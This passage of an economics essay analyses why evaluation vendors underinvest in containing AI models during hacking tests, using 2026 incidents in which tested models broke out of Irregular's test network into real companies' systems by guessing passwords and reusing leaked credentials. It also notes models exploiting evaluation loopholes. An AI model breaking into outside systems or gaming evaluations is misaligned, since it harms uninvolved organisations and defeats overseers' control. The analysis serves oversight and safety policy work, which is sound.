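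The prediction depends on customers punishing a firm more for harming them than for harming strangers. Finance provides good evidence of this. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how companies' share prices moved when British regulators announced penalties against them. At the time, the regulators normally announced a case only once, after finishing the investigation and setting the fine. This made it easier to separate the effect of the news from that of earlier rumours. The researchers also excluded cases where the information had leaked or the company had other important news at about the same time.

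When a company had wronged its customers or investors, its shareholders lost, on top of the fine, an average of almost nine times the fine's amount, which the researchers attribute to reputation. When the company had harmed people who did not trade with it, for example by failing to prevent money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Investors apparently expected customers to leave, or to demand better terms, only when the company had mistreated people like them.

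The study covered a few dozen cases involving listed companies, so its figures should not be applied directly to a private AI vendor. Its finding of no reputational loss may also be too strong for this market. A developer could take a break-in at an unrelated company as a sign that the vendor is careless with everything, or be embarrassed that its own model was responsible. The $2 million loss in the worked example allows for these reactions. The prediction only requires that a developer react more strongly to the theft of access to its own model than to a break-in at another company.

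A researcher could test whether vendors invest less in protecting outsiders than in protecting clients by comparing two sets of controls at the same vendor. One set protects the client, for example by limiting which employees can use the developer's model and recording every use. The other protects outsiders, for example by blocking unexpected network traffic and monitoring for runs that go wrong. Strong client protections and weak outsider protections would support the prediction. If both were weak, a general lack of skill would be a better explanation.

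The comparison would have to allow for cost. Companies have long been able to buy tools that protect passwords and restrict access, but tools that spot an AI model attacking the wrong target are newer, so a vendor might protect its clients better than outsiders because doing so is easier. Some controls also protect both groups, since a well-isolated network makes it harder for thieves to get in and for a model to get out.

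### Why outsiders cannot pay for protection

In the worked example, if the vendor raised its containment spending from $100,000 to $500,000, it would lose about $267,000 a year after counting the reduction in its own risk, while outsiders would gain about $1.07 million. Outsiders could pay the vendor $500,000 to do this and both sides would come out ahead, but nobody makes that bargain.

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain at no cost and their rights are clear, they will reach an efficient result whoever holds the rights. Suppose a factory's smoke dirties a neighbouring laundry, and a filter costs less than the damage. The factory will get a filter whether the law gives it the right to pollute, in which case the laundry will pay, or gives the laundry the right to clean air, in which case the factory will pay.

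Coase knew that real negotiation is costly, and containment is close to the worst case. The laundry knows which factory to negotiate with, but the company that shared its name with Irregular's invented target had no reason to contact Irregular before the test. Neither did the security firm that downloaded the malicious package. Nobody could have identified these victims in advance to negotiate with them.

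Even if all the possible victims knew about the risk, few would find it worthwhile to negotiate. If the harm in the worked example were equally likely to fall on any of a million organisations, better containment would be worth $1.07 a year to each, less than the value of the time it takes to read an email about it. Each would also do better to let the others pay, because a properly isolated test protects everyone. The vendor could protect only the organisations that paid, by blocking its models from reaching them, but that would closely resemble a protection racket.

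Giving outsiders the right to be left alone does not solve the problem, because the vendor would have to buy permission from everyone its models might harm and still would not know whom to ask. After a break-in, the vendor and the victim can identify each other and agree on compensation. That compensation can influence containment only if the vendor expected to pay it when it set its budget.

The vendor and its client can negotiate because they know each other and already have a contract, but they have reason to bargain only over their own losses. Economic research on AI supply chains suggests that the vendor may underinvest even in preventing those losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses one of Gordon and Loeb's functions to study a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal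 advice, cost the businesses money, so they will pay more for a safer model. The supplier may still invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit in higher fees. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, and the businesses that suffer from accidents are all paying customers. Outsiders harmed by a containment failure pay the vendor nothing, so it cannot recover the cost of protecting them by raising their fees.

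### What the formula leaves out

The probability function is the least certain part of the worked example. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that there is no simple way to find the probabilities of a threat and a breach, and Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of their families of functions describes a real case. The problem is worse for containment, because the failures that came to light in 2026 are few and researchers know little about what each vendor had spent.

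Changing the function that relates spending to risk affects some results more than others. If every $100,000 halved the remaining risk, as in Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, $200,000 would bring it to 5 per cent and $300,000 to 2.5 per cent. The vendor would spend about $147,000 and have a 7.2 per cent chance of failure, while the socially optimal spending would be about $464,000, with a 0.8 per cent chance. The vendor's tests would be nine times as likely to fail as they should be, instead of three times. But the yearly waste would be about $840,000, close to the $800,000 in the original example. The conclusion that the vendor spends too little is therefore safer than any particular failure rate.

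Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm cares only about average losses, so they exclude catastrophes. A company might reasonably pay more than $1 million to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million if such a loss would destroy it. The row with $160 million of harm to outsiders applies the formula to the kind of loss they exclude, and probably understates how much containment society would want.

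Another assumption is that the firm can reduce its vulnerability but not the threat. A vendor has some control over both, since clear instructions and solvable challenges make the AI model less likely to attack an outsider, often at little cost. The dollar figures also omit what the public loses when containment makes a test less realistic, so the best level of containment may be lower than the example suggests.

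The formula also covers only a single period, while the AI models under test keep getting more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often exploited loopholes in evaluations. A model that is good at finding loopholes may also be good at finding openings in a network.

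Suppose that new models raise the risk from the original 20 per cent to 80 per cent. A vendor that kept its budget at $100,000 would now have a 40 per cent chance of failure each year. If it recalculated, it would spend $300,000 and still have a 20 per cent chance. The socially optimal budget would be $1.1 million, which would reduce the chance to 6.7 per cent. Under Gordon and Loeb's second family, the vendor might respond to a more dangerous model by spending less, because very vulnerable systems can cost too much to protect. In one of their examples, a firm with $400,000 at stake should invest only if its vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 per cent.

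A more recent paper, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), lets the budget change over time. It simulates an organisation whose defences lose value as technology advances and which faces attacks in bursts, with each attack making another more likely for a while. An organisation that raised its spending after each attack gained up to 15 per cent more net benefit than one with the best fixed budget. Faster obsolescence reduced the incentive to invest, since each dollar bought protection for a shorter time. Rapid progress in AI could therefore weaken a vendor's incentive to buy containment just as outsiders need more of it.

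To adjust its budget, the vendor also has to know when something has gone wrong. The simulated organisation sees every attack as it happens, but Irregular didn't know about an incident until a client told it.

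## How care weakens when developers, vendors and victims share the task

In the worked example, the vendor controlled all the containment. In a real test, the vendor builds the network, the developer may write the model's instructions, and both can read the records afterwards. Outsiders decide how well to secure their own systems. Each party may take less care because it expects the others to take some.

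### Who could have stopped the break-ins

Irregular ran the network with the open connection and chose the company name that turned out to be real. Anthropic wrote the prompt that told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic lists precautions "on both our side and our partner's" that could have prevented its July incidents or made them less likely. Someone could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs during the runs, or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Telling Claude about the internet connection in the prompt might also have changed how it treated the real systems it found.

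The outsiders' security was weak too. Claude got in through weak passwords, services that required no login and, in one case, a debug page that displayed credentials. Sabin reports that Gemini guessed passwords at one company and used credentials from a public repository at the other two. Irregular says that most frontier models could easily exploit the domain that shared its invented company's name, because it lacked several common security practices. The outsiders already had a reason to fix these weaknesses, since doing so would also have kept out ordinary criminals. Whether their carelessness should reduce what a tester owes them is a question of liability.

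A break-in required several failures at once, and the developer, the vendor or the victim might have prevented it. This made the tests safer than a single barrier would have, but it also gave each party a reason to rely on the others.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian treats reliability as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it. People tend to contribute too little to such goods, which economists call free-riding. How much they contribute depends on how their efforts combine, and Varian distinguishes three cases.

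In a total-effort system, reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, as when several people search a field for a lost ring. In a weakest-link system, it depends on whoever does the least, as when each household along a river maintains its own stretch of flood wall. In a best-shot system, it depends on whoever does the most, as when a group of hikers follows the person with the best map.

To see how the three cases differ, suppose a developer and a vendor each decide how many hours to spend preventing a break-in. Each hour costs $100. A break-in would cost the developer $800,000 and the vendor $450,000, and its probability after h effective hours is 0.2/(1 + h/100). Working alone, the developer would spend 300 hours and the vendor 200.

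| How efforts combine | What the parties do | Chance of a break-in | What would be best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Developer 300 hours, vendor none | 5% | 400 hours in total; 4% |
| Weakest link | 200 hours each | 6.7% | About 254 hours each; 5.7% |
| Best shot | Either developer 300 hours or vendor 200, and the other none | 5% or 6.7% | 400 hours by one of them; 4% |

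When the two parties' hours add up, the vendor does nothing, because the developer's 300 hours already exceed the 200 the vendor wanted. In the weakest-link case, the vendor stops at 200 and so does the developer, since any extra hours would be wasted. The two could also get stuck below 200. If each expects the other to work only 50 hours, neither will work more than 50.

In the best-shot case, either the vendor or the developer does all the work. If the vendor has already put in 200 hours, the developer would have to spend $30,000 on 300 hours of its own to reduce its expected loss by about $13,000.

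Varian finds that, in general, when reliability depends on total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. When reliability depends on the weakest link, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of effort. Adding parties therefore tends to make total-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable. The table also leaves out losses to outsiders. If a break-in cost outsiders $3.75 million, the right amount of total effort would be 900 hours.

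### Which controls fit which case

Network isolation is mostly a weakest-link problem. A model needs only one open route to get out, however firmly the others are closed. Anthropic had separated these tests from its own sensitive systems and customer data, and Irregular has found no evidence that any customer's systems were breached. But that separation did not close the route from Irregular's test machines to everyone else's systems.

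Reading transcripts is closer to Varian's total-effort case, because each additional batch that either party reads improves the chance of finding a stray run. His model predicts that one party will do most of the work in this case. The July review partly fits that prediction. Anthropic started the review and identified all three incidents before it told Irregular, although the two then investigated together.

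Anthropic is moving 150 product engineers to work focused primarily on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. If some of them read transcripts from outside tests, vendors will have less reason to read them too. But if they secure Anthropic's side of a network connection, the benefit to outsiders will depend on whether the vendor secures the other side.

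Checking the internet connection before a test is a best-shot task, because one engineer can do it for everybody by trying to open a public website from a test machine. The check takes almost no effort, so the main danger is that each party thinks the other has done it. Anthropic attributes the false statement in its prompt to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which now plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each challenge's setup and assumptions.

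The security of outsiders' systems is another weakest-link problem, at least when any target would serve the model's purpose. Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. A company that fixes its passwords protects itself, but a model may then move on to one that hasn't.

Designers can partly change which case applies by adding layers. If a monitor can halt a stray run by itself, a hole in the network is no longer enough to make containment fail. The network and the monitor then back each other up, and the best-shot temptation returns. The engineer who configures the network is tempted to take less care because the monitor may stop what the network misses.

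### When one firm's failure harms another

Varian's parties look after a single system. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied firms that own separate systems but endanger one another. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta. The bag passed through Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it.

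Suppose there are two identical firms, each of which would lose 1,000 in a disaster. An unprotected firm has a 10 per cent chance of causing its own disaster and a 20 per cent chance of passing one to its neighbour. Protection costs 90 and removes both of these risks, but it can't stop a disaster that arrives from the neighbour. The firms choose at the same time, without talking to each other, and each has these expected costs:

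| | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | A: 90; B: 90 | A: 290; B: 100 |
| **A does not protect** | A: 100; B: 290 | A: 280; B: 280 |

If B protects, A will too, because protection costs 90 and going without it carries a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of 100. If B does not protect, A will not either. Paying 90 would still leave A with an expected loss of 200 from B, for a total of 290. Without protection, A's expected cost is 280, made up of 100 from its own failures and 180 from B's. The loss from B falls to 180 because a disaster from B adds nothing in the 10 per cent of cases where A has already caused its own.

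If a firm's own-breach probability is p, the contamination probability is q and the loss is L, the firm should pay at most pL for protection when its neighbour protects and p(1 − q)L when the neighbour does not. Here those limits are 100 and 80. Because the price of 90 lies between them, there are two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither firm can do better by changing its choice alone. Either both firms protect, at a combined cost of 180, or neither does, at a combined cost of 560.

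This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating even when the other cooperates. Here, a firm that trusts the other to protect would rather protect too, so an agreement between them could hold without penalties. Sometimes persuading one firm is enough. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) allows the firms to differ and gives conditions under which a change by some firms leads the rest to follow. If a grant of 15 cut B's cost to 75, B would protect whatever A did, and A would then protect too. The total gain to everyone, including whoever paid the grant, would be 380.

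The lower threshold can depend heavily on the number of firms. In the airline model, it stays near 80 however many unprotected airlines there are, because a dangerous bag goes to only one other airline. In a computer network, however, a virus on one machine can reach all the others. If each unprotected firm had a separate 20 per cent chance of contaminating every other firm, the threshold would fall to 51 with four firms and 13 with ten, because a firm that invested in protection alone would remove only one of many sources of risk.

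### How well the airline model fits AI testing

One event in 2026 resembled the transferred bag, in that one model's stray actions enabled another's. During AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's model had left publicly accessible, according to OpenAI.

One vendor's failure probably harms other vendors more often through damage to reputation. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes pressure on outside testers in general, although the three cases it covers all involved Irregular. Matt Fredrikson, the head of the rival testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that the field probably needs new best practices. If a scandal led governments or developers to restrict all outside hacking tests, a careful vendor would lose business because of a careless rival's failure.

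Kunreuther and Heal's central assumption, that a firm suffers the full loss only once however many failures occur, is doubtful for most scandals. If losses added up, an unprotected firm with an unprotected neighbour would expect to lose 300, and paying for protection would reduce its total cost to 290. It would protect itself whatever its neighbour did. A vendor whose reputation has suffered from a rival's scandal usually still has clients to lose through a failure of its own. A rival's lack of protection discourages a vendor from protecting itself only when the resulting scandal would be so severe that the vendor's own conduct stopped mattering, as under a ban on outside testing.

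A rival's failure can also help a more careful vendor, because some of the rival's clients may switch to it if they can tell which vendors are careful. News of a failure can also inform others, as when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The airline model leaves out both effects. It also treats protection as all or nothing, whereas a vendor can buy a little more or a little less.

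The model does not include outsiders. If protection cost each firm 300, the two firms together would pay 600 with it and 560 without it, so they would be better off without it, even if a thousand outsiders were also harmed. An agreement between vendors could therefore stop them from endangering one another and still leave outsiders with too little protection. This is a reason for caution about the white paper on best practices that Irregular is preparing and OpenAI plans to join. Developers and vendors may willingly follow a shared standard, but they will prefer one based on their own losses.

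### One vendor, several developers

Irregular says in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that both OpenAI and Anthropic use its evaluation suite. Meta and Google were also clients.

Sharing a vendor changes the pattern of failures more than their average number. Suppose each vendor independently has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault in a given year, and a fault affects all its clients. If four developers use separate vendors, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one developer is affected and a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four are. If they share a vendor, both chances are 10 per cent. The average number of affected developers is 0.4 a year either way. With a shared vendor, failures are rarer but affect more developers at once, which matters to an insurer that would receive all the claims together.

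Repairs spread in the same way. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new process for containing them. That decision protected outsiders from every client's models. Four separate vendors would each have had to find and fix the fault. A shared vendor can also pass on a warning, as Irregular did when it notified OpenAI.

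A vendor's containment covers every model tested on its network. The developer can add protection that applies at every vendor by training the model to stop when it reaches a real system. In its September post, Anthropic says it has added a misconfigured hacking challenge with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, which should show whether a model goes out of bounds when it gets stuck.

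A repair prompted by one client's check helps every client, so each client may leave the checking to the others. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that, for the same reason, adding backups to a system that depends on people can make it less reliable.

Suppose that a thorough check of the vendor's network costs a client $20,000, and that a fault nobody finds would cost each client $100,000. A vendor's only client will always check. If there are several identical clients who can't coordinate, each checks some of the time. In equilibrium, checking and skipping have the same expected cost for each client, which requires a 20 per cent chance that all the other clients skip. With two clients, each skips 20 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody checks is 4 per cent. With four, each skips 58 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody checks rises to 12 per cent. That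 chance approaches 20 per cent as the number of clients grows.

The clients could avoid this by appointing one of them to check, or by having the vendor commission a single inspection and share the results with all of them. In the example, the appointed client would have no reason to break the agreement, because it would rather pay $20,000 than lose $100,000.

It is unclear how far free-riding explains the events of 2026. No affected developer is known to have found the open connection before Anthropic's review in late July. That is consistent with free-riding, but also with every client believing that the network was sealed and seeing no need to check. None of the four has said that it was relying on the others.

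Developers also can't easily leave some checks to other clients. Each developer's transcripts are confidential, so other clients can't search them, and if a developer's model breaks into a company, news reports will name that developer. Free-riding should therefore be worse for checks on the shared network than for transcript reviews. Researchers could test this by comparing how much clients spent on each.

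### Paying a shared supplier for safety

One advantage of a shared vendor is that it can spread the cost of containment across its clients. Suppose a repair costs $100,000 and would save each of four clients $40,000. No client would pay for it alone, but together they would gain $160,000. If the vendor can recover only half of that through higher fees, it receives $80,000 and doesn't make the repair. The clients would be better off covering the remaining $20,000 together, but each negotiates its own contract.

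The same problem can cause the AI supplier in Tsoy's model to underinvest. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a separate fee with each business that uses its AI model. Those businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. The supplier's investment makes the AI model safer for all of them, so the value of that investment grows with the number of businesses.

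A supplier that charges a flat fee and has half the bargaining power collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the whole industry's profit, if the benefit of the data grows with the square root of the amount. This holds as long as the businesses also invest in safety themselves. They invest less when the supplier collects more data, but never so much less that the overall level of safety falls.

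The competing businesses tend to make the opposite mistake, investing more than would maximise the industry's profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the business but not for the industry as a whole, because its rivals lose them. Under Tsoy's formulas, if four businesses sell moderately similar products and accidents fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, each business aims for about 41 per cent more data than would maximise industry profit.

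Even that may not be enough. In the same example, the businesses invest about 6 per cent less than the level that would be best for profits and customers together, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to customers. Fiercer competition among more businesses can also push investment above that level.

The supplier's reason for underinvesting applies well to evaluation vendors. Irregular's network serves several competing developers, and each gains from better containment but would prefer the others to pay for it. Developers are less likely than Tsoy's businesses to overinvest. A travel agency with a safer chatbot pays for fewer accidents and can win customers from its rivals, but few people choose an AI model because its developer inspected a vendor's network. Tsoy also assumes that a business's own safety work benefits only that business, but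 a developer that finds a fault in a shared network helps its competitors too, so free-riding is more tempting than in the model.

The lesser errors in Tsoy's model become steadily rarer as the supplier adds training data. An open network connection, however, can go unnoticed through thousands of runs and then lead to a serious break-in. The model also assumes that accidents harm the businesses that pay for safety, but a break-in can harm outsiders too. A developer will pay to prevent outsiders' losses only to the extent that it expects to suffer for them, so the vendor's budget would be too small even if every client paid the full value of its own protection.

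## Why buyers cannot easily tell a careful vendor from a careless one

A developer may be willing to pay for containment that protects its own interests, but the developer has to know which vendors provide it. If it can't tell, it will pay careful and careless vendors the same price, and the careful ones may not recover what they spend on containment. Economists call this a lemons market, after the American slang for a bad car.

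### A small market for hacking tests

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why good used cars are hard to sell. Owners learn over time whether their cars are good, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The cars left on the market are then worse on average, and buyers offer even less.

The same thing can happen to vendors. Suppose, in a new worked example, that ten vendors sell hacking tests, five of them careful and five careless.

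| | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a test | $260,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of a containment failure | 1% | 10% |
| Value of the test to the developer | $300,000 | $210,000 |

The values are based on the assumptions that a test with no risk of failure is worth $310,000 and that a failure costs the developer $1 million and harms nobody else.

A developer that could tell the vendors apart would pay for care, which is worth $90,000 to it and costs $60,000. A developer that can't tell will pay at most the average value, $255,000, $5,000 less than a careful vendor's costs. The careful vendors therefore leave the market or cut their containment. Once developers realise that only careless vendors remain, they pay no more than $210,000. Each test then produces a net benefit of $10,000 instead of $40,000.

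Starting with a larger share of careful vendors would not help for long. If nine of the ten were careful, the average test would be worth $291,000, and all ten could cover their costs. But a vendor can change the quality of its tests more easily than an owner can change the quality of a used car. A vendor that stopped taking care would save $60,000 and lower the average value by only $9,000.

Akerlof pointed out that in such markets the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. If one careless vendor spent $60,000 to become careful, developers would be willing to pay each of the ten vendors $9,000 more. Together the vendors would gain up to $90,000, but the one that spent the $60,000 would get only $9,000.

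Akerlof also showed that a market can disappear. In a version of his example scaled to dollars, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. At any other price up to $2,000, the average car on offer is also worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though every one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

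Evaluation is less likely to disappear, because developers need the results and even a poorly contained test can provide them. In the example above, the market continues with only careless vendors.

### Lemons in the security industry

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) used Akerlof's model to explain a common complaint among security specialists, that bad products drive out good ones. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) applied the model to software. Software companies can claim that their products are secure, but buyers have no reason to believe them and won't pay extra for protection they can't measure, so the companies have little reason to invest in it.

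Anderson and Moore added that even a software vendor often doesn't know how secure its product is. This complicates the comparison with Akerlof's sellers, who know what they are selling. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) rejects the lemons model for this reason. It argues that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers, and calls the result a market for silver bullets. In a survey it cites, nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. But the survey covered companies that use security controls, not those that sell them, and the post concedes that it does not settle the question.

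The Irregular cases partly support this objection. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the open connection until late July, so Irregular could not have been hiding it. But a vendor does know how many hours its staff spent checking the network. Anderson and Moore call this kind of problem hidden action, in which one party to a deal can affect the outcome without the other seeing what it does.

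The lemons model therefore fits a vendor's effort better than the resulting security. In the example, a careless vendor knows it has saved $60,000 on precautions. If vendors also misjudge which precautions work, some will pay for the wrong ones, and showing buyers how much each vendor spends will not correct that.

### What a developer can observe

Before a test, a developer can read the vendor's procedures and ask how it has set up the network. The vendor's answer may be wrong, or the developer may misunderstand it, as happened with Anthropic and Irregular. The developer also has little to compare the answer with, because other developers' contracts are confidential.

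An inspection can also go out of date. Irregular notes that people constantly create new domains, so a company name invented for a test may be unused when engineers design the test but belong to a real company by the time it runs. Irregular now wants to check for such overlaps before each run.

During the test, the developer can record the model's commands and the results, but it does not automatically see the vendor's network settings. To spot an attack on a machine outside the exercise, the developer also needs the vendor to explain which machines are included.

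The developer can search its records afterwards, but even a determined search can miss something. Anthropic's first review relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed the January break-in. Anthropic found the missing transcripts only while gathering others to share with METR.

A developer has even less information about failures that affected other clients. When Martin asked about further cases in August, Irregular's spokesperson said there were "no current open issues" but would not clarify whether "issues" meant faults in the test environment or undisclosed incidents. A developer considering Irregular could have asked privately but would have had to trust the answer.

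Failures are also too rare for a clean record to prove much. In the example, a developer that thinks a vendor is equally likely to be careful or careless should be only 52 per cent confident that it is careful after one job without a failure, and 72 per cent confident after ten. This assumes that the developer notices every failure. If it notices only one in ten, it should be only 52 per cent confident after ten apparently clean jobs.

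### When buyers can see quality but won't pay for it

In the example so far, the developer bears the whole $1 million loss. If it instead bears $100,000 and outsiders bear the other $900,000, a careful vendor reduces the developer's expected loss by only $9,000. That vendor still costs $60,000 more, so even a developer that knew everything about both vendors would hire the careless one.

In both versions of the example, the careless test produces $30,000 less net benefit than the careful one, but the developer ends up with it for different reasons. In the lemons market, the developer wants a careful vendor but can't identify one. When outsiders bear most of the harm, the developer may know which vendor is careful and decide that care is not worth the price.

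| | A failure harms the buyer | A failure harms only outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer can see containment** | The buyer pays for a careful vendor. | The buyer knows which vendor is careful but hires the cheaper one. |
| **Buyer cannot see containment** | The buyer wants a careful vendor but cannot identify one. Information alone solves this problem. | The buyer hires the cheaper vendor, and information alone would not change that. |

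Most real tests fall between the two columns, because the developer and outsiders each bear part of the loss from a failure. In the example, a developer that could observe a vendor's containment would pay for it only if the developer bore at least two thirds of the loss, or about $667,000.

Anderson's paper includes cases that resemble the top right of the table. In one, which he credits to Varian, people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. In another, managers often buy products they know to be inferior from well-known suppliers because they are unlikely to be fired for it. Better information about the products would not change either decision.

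Researchers could find out which problem matters more by giving developers reliable containment ratings before they choose a vendor. If the main obstacle is that developers can't tell how good a vendor's containment is, highly rated vendors should win more work or charge higher prices. The ratings should make little difference if the main obstacle is instead that developers care too little about harm to outsiders.

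The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. Anthropic now asks outside testers for specific containment measures, so it evidently values them somewhat. But it published its list of measures only after the break-ins became public, when harm to outsiders had also become embarrassing for Anthropic.

### Why speed may crowd out containment

Developers know when a vendor's report arrives and can judge whether its scenarios were realistic, but they usually see the vendor's containment only when it fails. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to pay someone whose work is only partly measurable.

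Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how carefully the contractor handles details. If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, the contractor will shift effort from detail to speed, because only speed earns extra money. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract in this case pays a flat fee with no bonus, even though the homeowner values punctuality and can measure it.

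Their proof assumes that the renovation is worthless without some attention to detail, and that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. Under a flat fee, the contractor gains nothing by favouring speed, so is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The researchers note that bonuses or penalties for timing are more common in commercial construction, where buyers can better specify and check quality.

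The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical vendor whose team will work 60 hours for a flat fee. Each hour spent speeding up the test is worth $1,000 to the developer. Each of the first 20 hours spent checking containment prevents $3,000 of expected harm, and further checking prevents none. The team should spend 20 hours on checks, which prevent $60,000 of expected harm and cost $20,000 in lost speed. If the developer offers even a small hourly bonus for speed, the team will spend all 60 hours on speed.

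A developer that bore all the harm would drop the bonus. If it bore only a tenth of the harm, the checks would save it $6,000 but cost it $20,000 in delays, so it would want the team to skip them. A flat fee protects outsiders only if the buyer has a reason to ask for containment.

Irregular's usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours is an example of the speed developers get. It does not prove that developers pay extra for speed, or that a deadline caused anyone at Irregular to skip a check. Irregular has not said that it was short of time.

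Even without a formal bonus, a developer can reward speed by giving its next job to the vendor that finished soonest. Anderson saw something similar in an older market, where companies paid outside firms to evaluate the security of their products. The companies had an incentive to choose whichever firm asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished fastest. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for AI audits partly to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors.

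Time pressure might explain why a vendor would cut short its reading of thousands of logs, which takes days. It is a weak explanation for not testing whether a machine can reach the internet, since that test takes minutes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. Irregular is setting up a dedicated internal team to challenge its assumptions about security, containment and control of the models. If that team's pay does not depend on turnaround, it has less reason to rush. But Irregular still decides how many people to put on the team and whether to delay a report when the team finds a problem.

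### Reputation and repeat business

Developers release new models regularly, so a careless vendor risks losing future work. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that threat is enough to keep sellers honest without help from the courts. They assumed that if a seller cheats one customer, all the others find out and stop buying.

They found that even then, sellers will cheat if competition has pushed prices down to cost, because a seller that makes no profit has nothing to lose when its customers leave. A seller will stay honest only if it earns a profit on every sale and the present value of its future profits is greater than what it would gain by cutting quality once.

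Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise found that high-quality goods must sell for more than they cost. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the price at which a seller will maintain its quality:

p = c + r(c − c₀)

Here c is the cost of a careful test, c₀ is the cost of a careless one, and r is the interest rate over the time between sales. A vendor that cheats once and leaves the market earns p − c₀. A vendor that stays careful earns p − c on this job and every later one, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. The two amounts are equal when p is Shapiro's price.

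If a vendor runs one test a quarter and the quarterly interest rate is 2.5 per cent, the necessary premium is 2.5 per cent of $60,000, or $1,500. Reputation is therefore a cheap way to maintain quality when buyers learn after every sale how careful the seller was.

Buyers learn about a vendor's containment only when it fails. Shapiro considers features whose quality is hard to detect even after purchase, such as those meant to improve safety. If buyers fail to discover the true quality with probability γ, r in the formula becomes r/(1 − γ). The careless vendor in the example fails in 10 per cent of its jobs, so γ is at least 90 per cent, and the premium is at least ten times what it would be if buyers always discovered the quality. The premium rises further if buyers never hear of some failures.

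Careful vendors sometimes fail too. If buyers abandon them when that happens, staying careful is less rewarding, so the premium has to be even higher. The last column of the table adds this effect to Shapiro's formula.

| Share of failures that buyers hear about | Premium under Shapiro's formula | Premium if careful vendors also lose their clients after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All | $15,000 | $23,000 |
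| Half | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| One in five | $75,000 | $90,000 |
| One in ten | $150,000 | $173,000 |

Competition would push the price of a careless test down to $200,000. A careful test is worth $90,000 more to a developer, so a careful vendor can charge at most $290,000, a premium of $30,000 over its costs. In this example, reputation keeps vendors careful if buyers hear about every failure. If buyers hear about half, it works only if they forgive careful vendors for bad luck, and if they hear about one in five, it doesn't work. Klein and Leffler note that the premium must also be higher if buyers forget past failures or new buyers have never heard of them.

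A vendor's incentive to be careful weakens less when buyers learn of failures late than when they never learn of them. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. But if buyers discovered every careless job after three quarters instead of one, the premium in the example would rise only from $1,500 to about $4,600, so the seven weeks that Constantin counts between the first and last developers' disclosures should matter little to a vendor's incentives. Without Anthropic's review, however, the Irregular break-ins might have stayed hidden.

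Some features of this market should make reputation stronger than in the example. There are only a few frontier developers, they follow the same news, and a disgraced vendor could not easily return under another name. But few other vendors may be able to do the work, which would make a client's threat to leave less believable.

All these premiums assume that the developer bears the whole loss. If outsiders bear 90 per cent of it, the developer will pay at most $9,000 extra for care that costs $60,000, so no premium it would agree to can cover the cost, however fast news spreads. Reputation then protects outsiders only if a vendor that harms them loses clients. The study by Armour and colleagues suggests that customers may react less strongly when a company has harmed strangers.

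### How a careful vendor could prove itself

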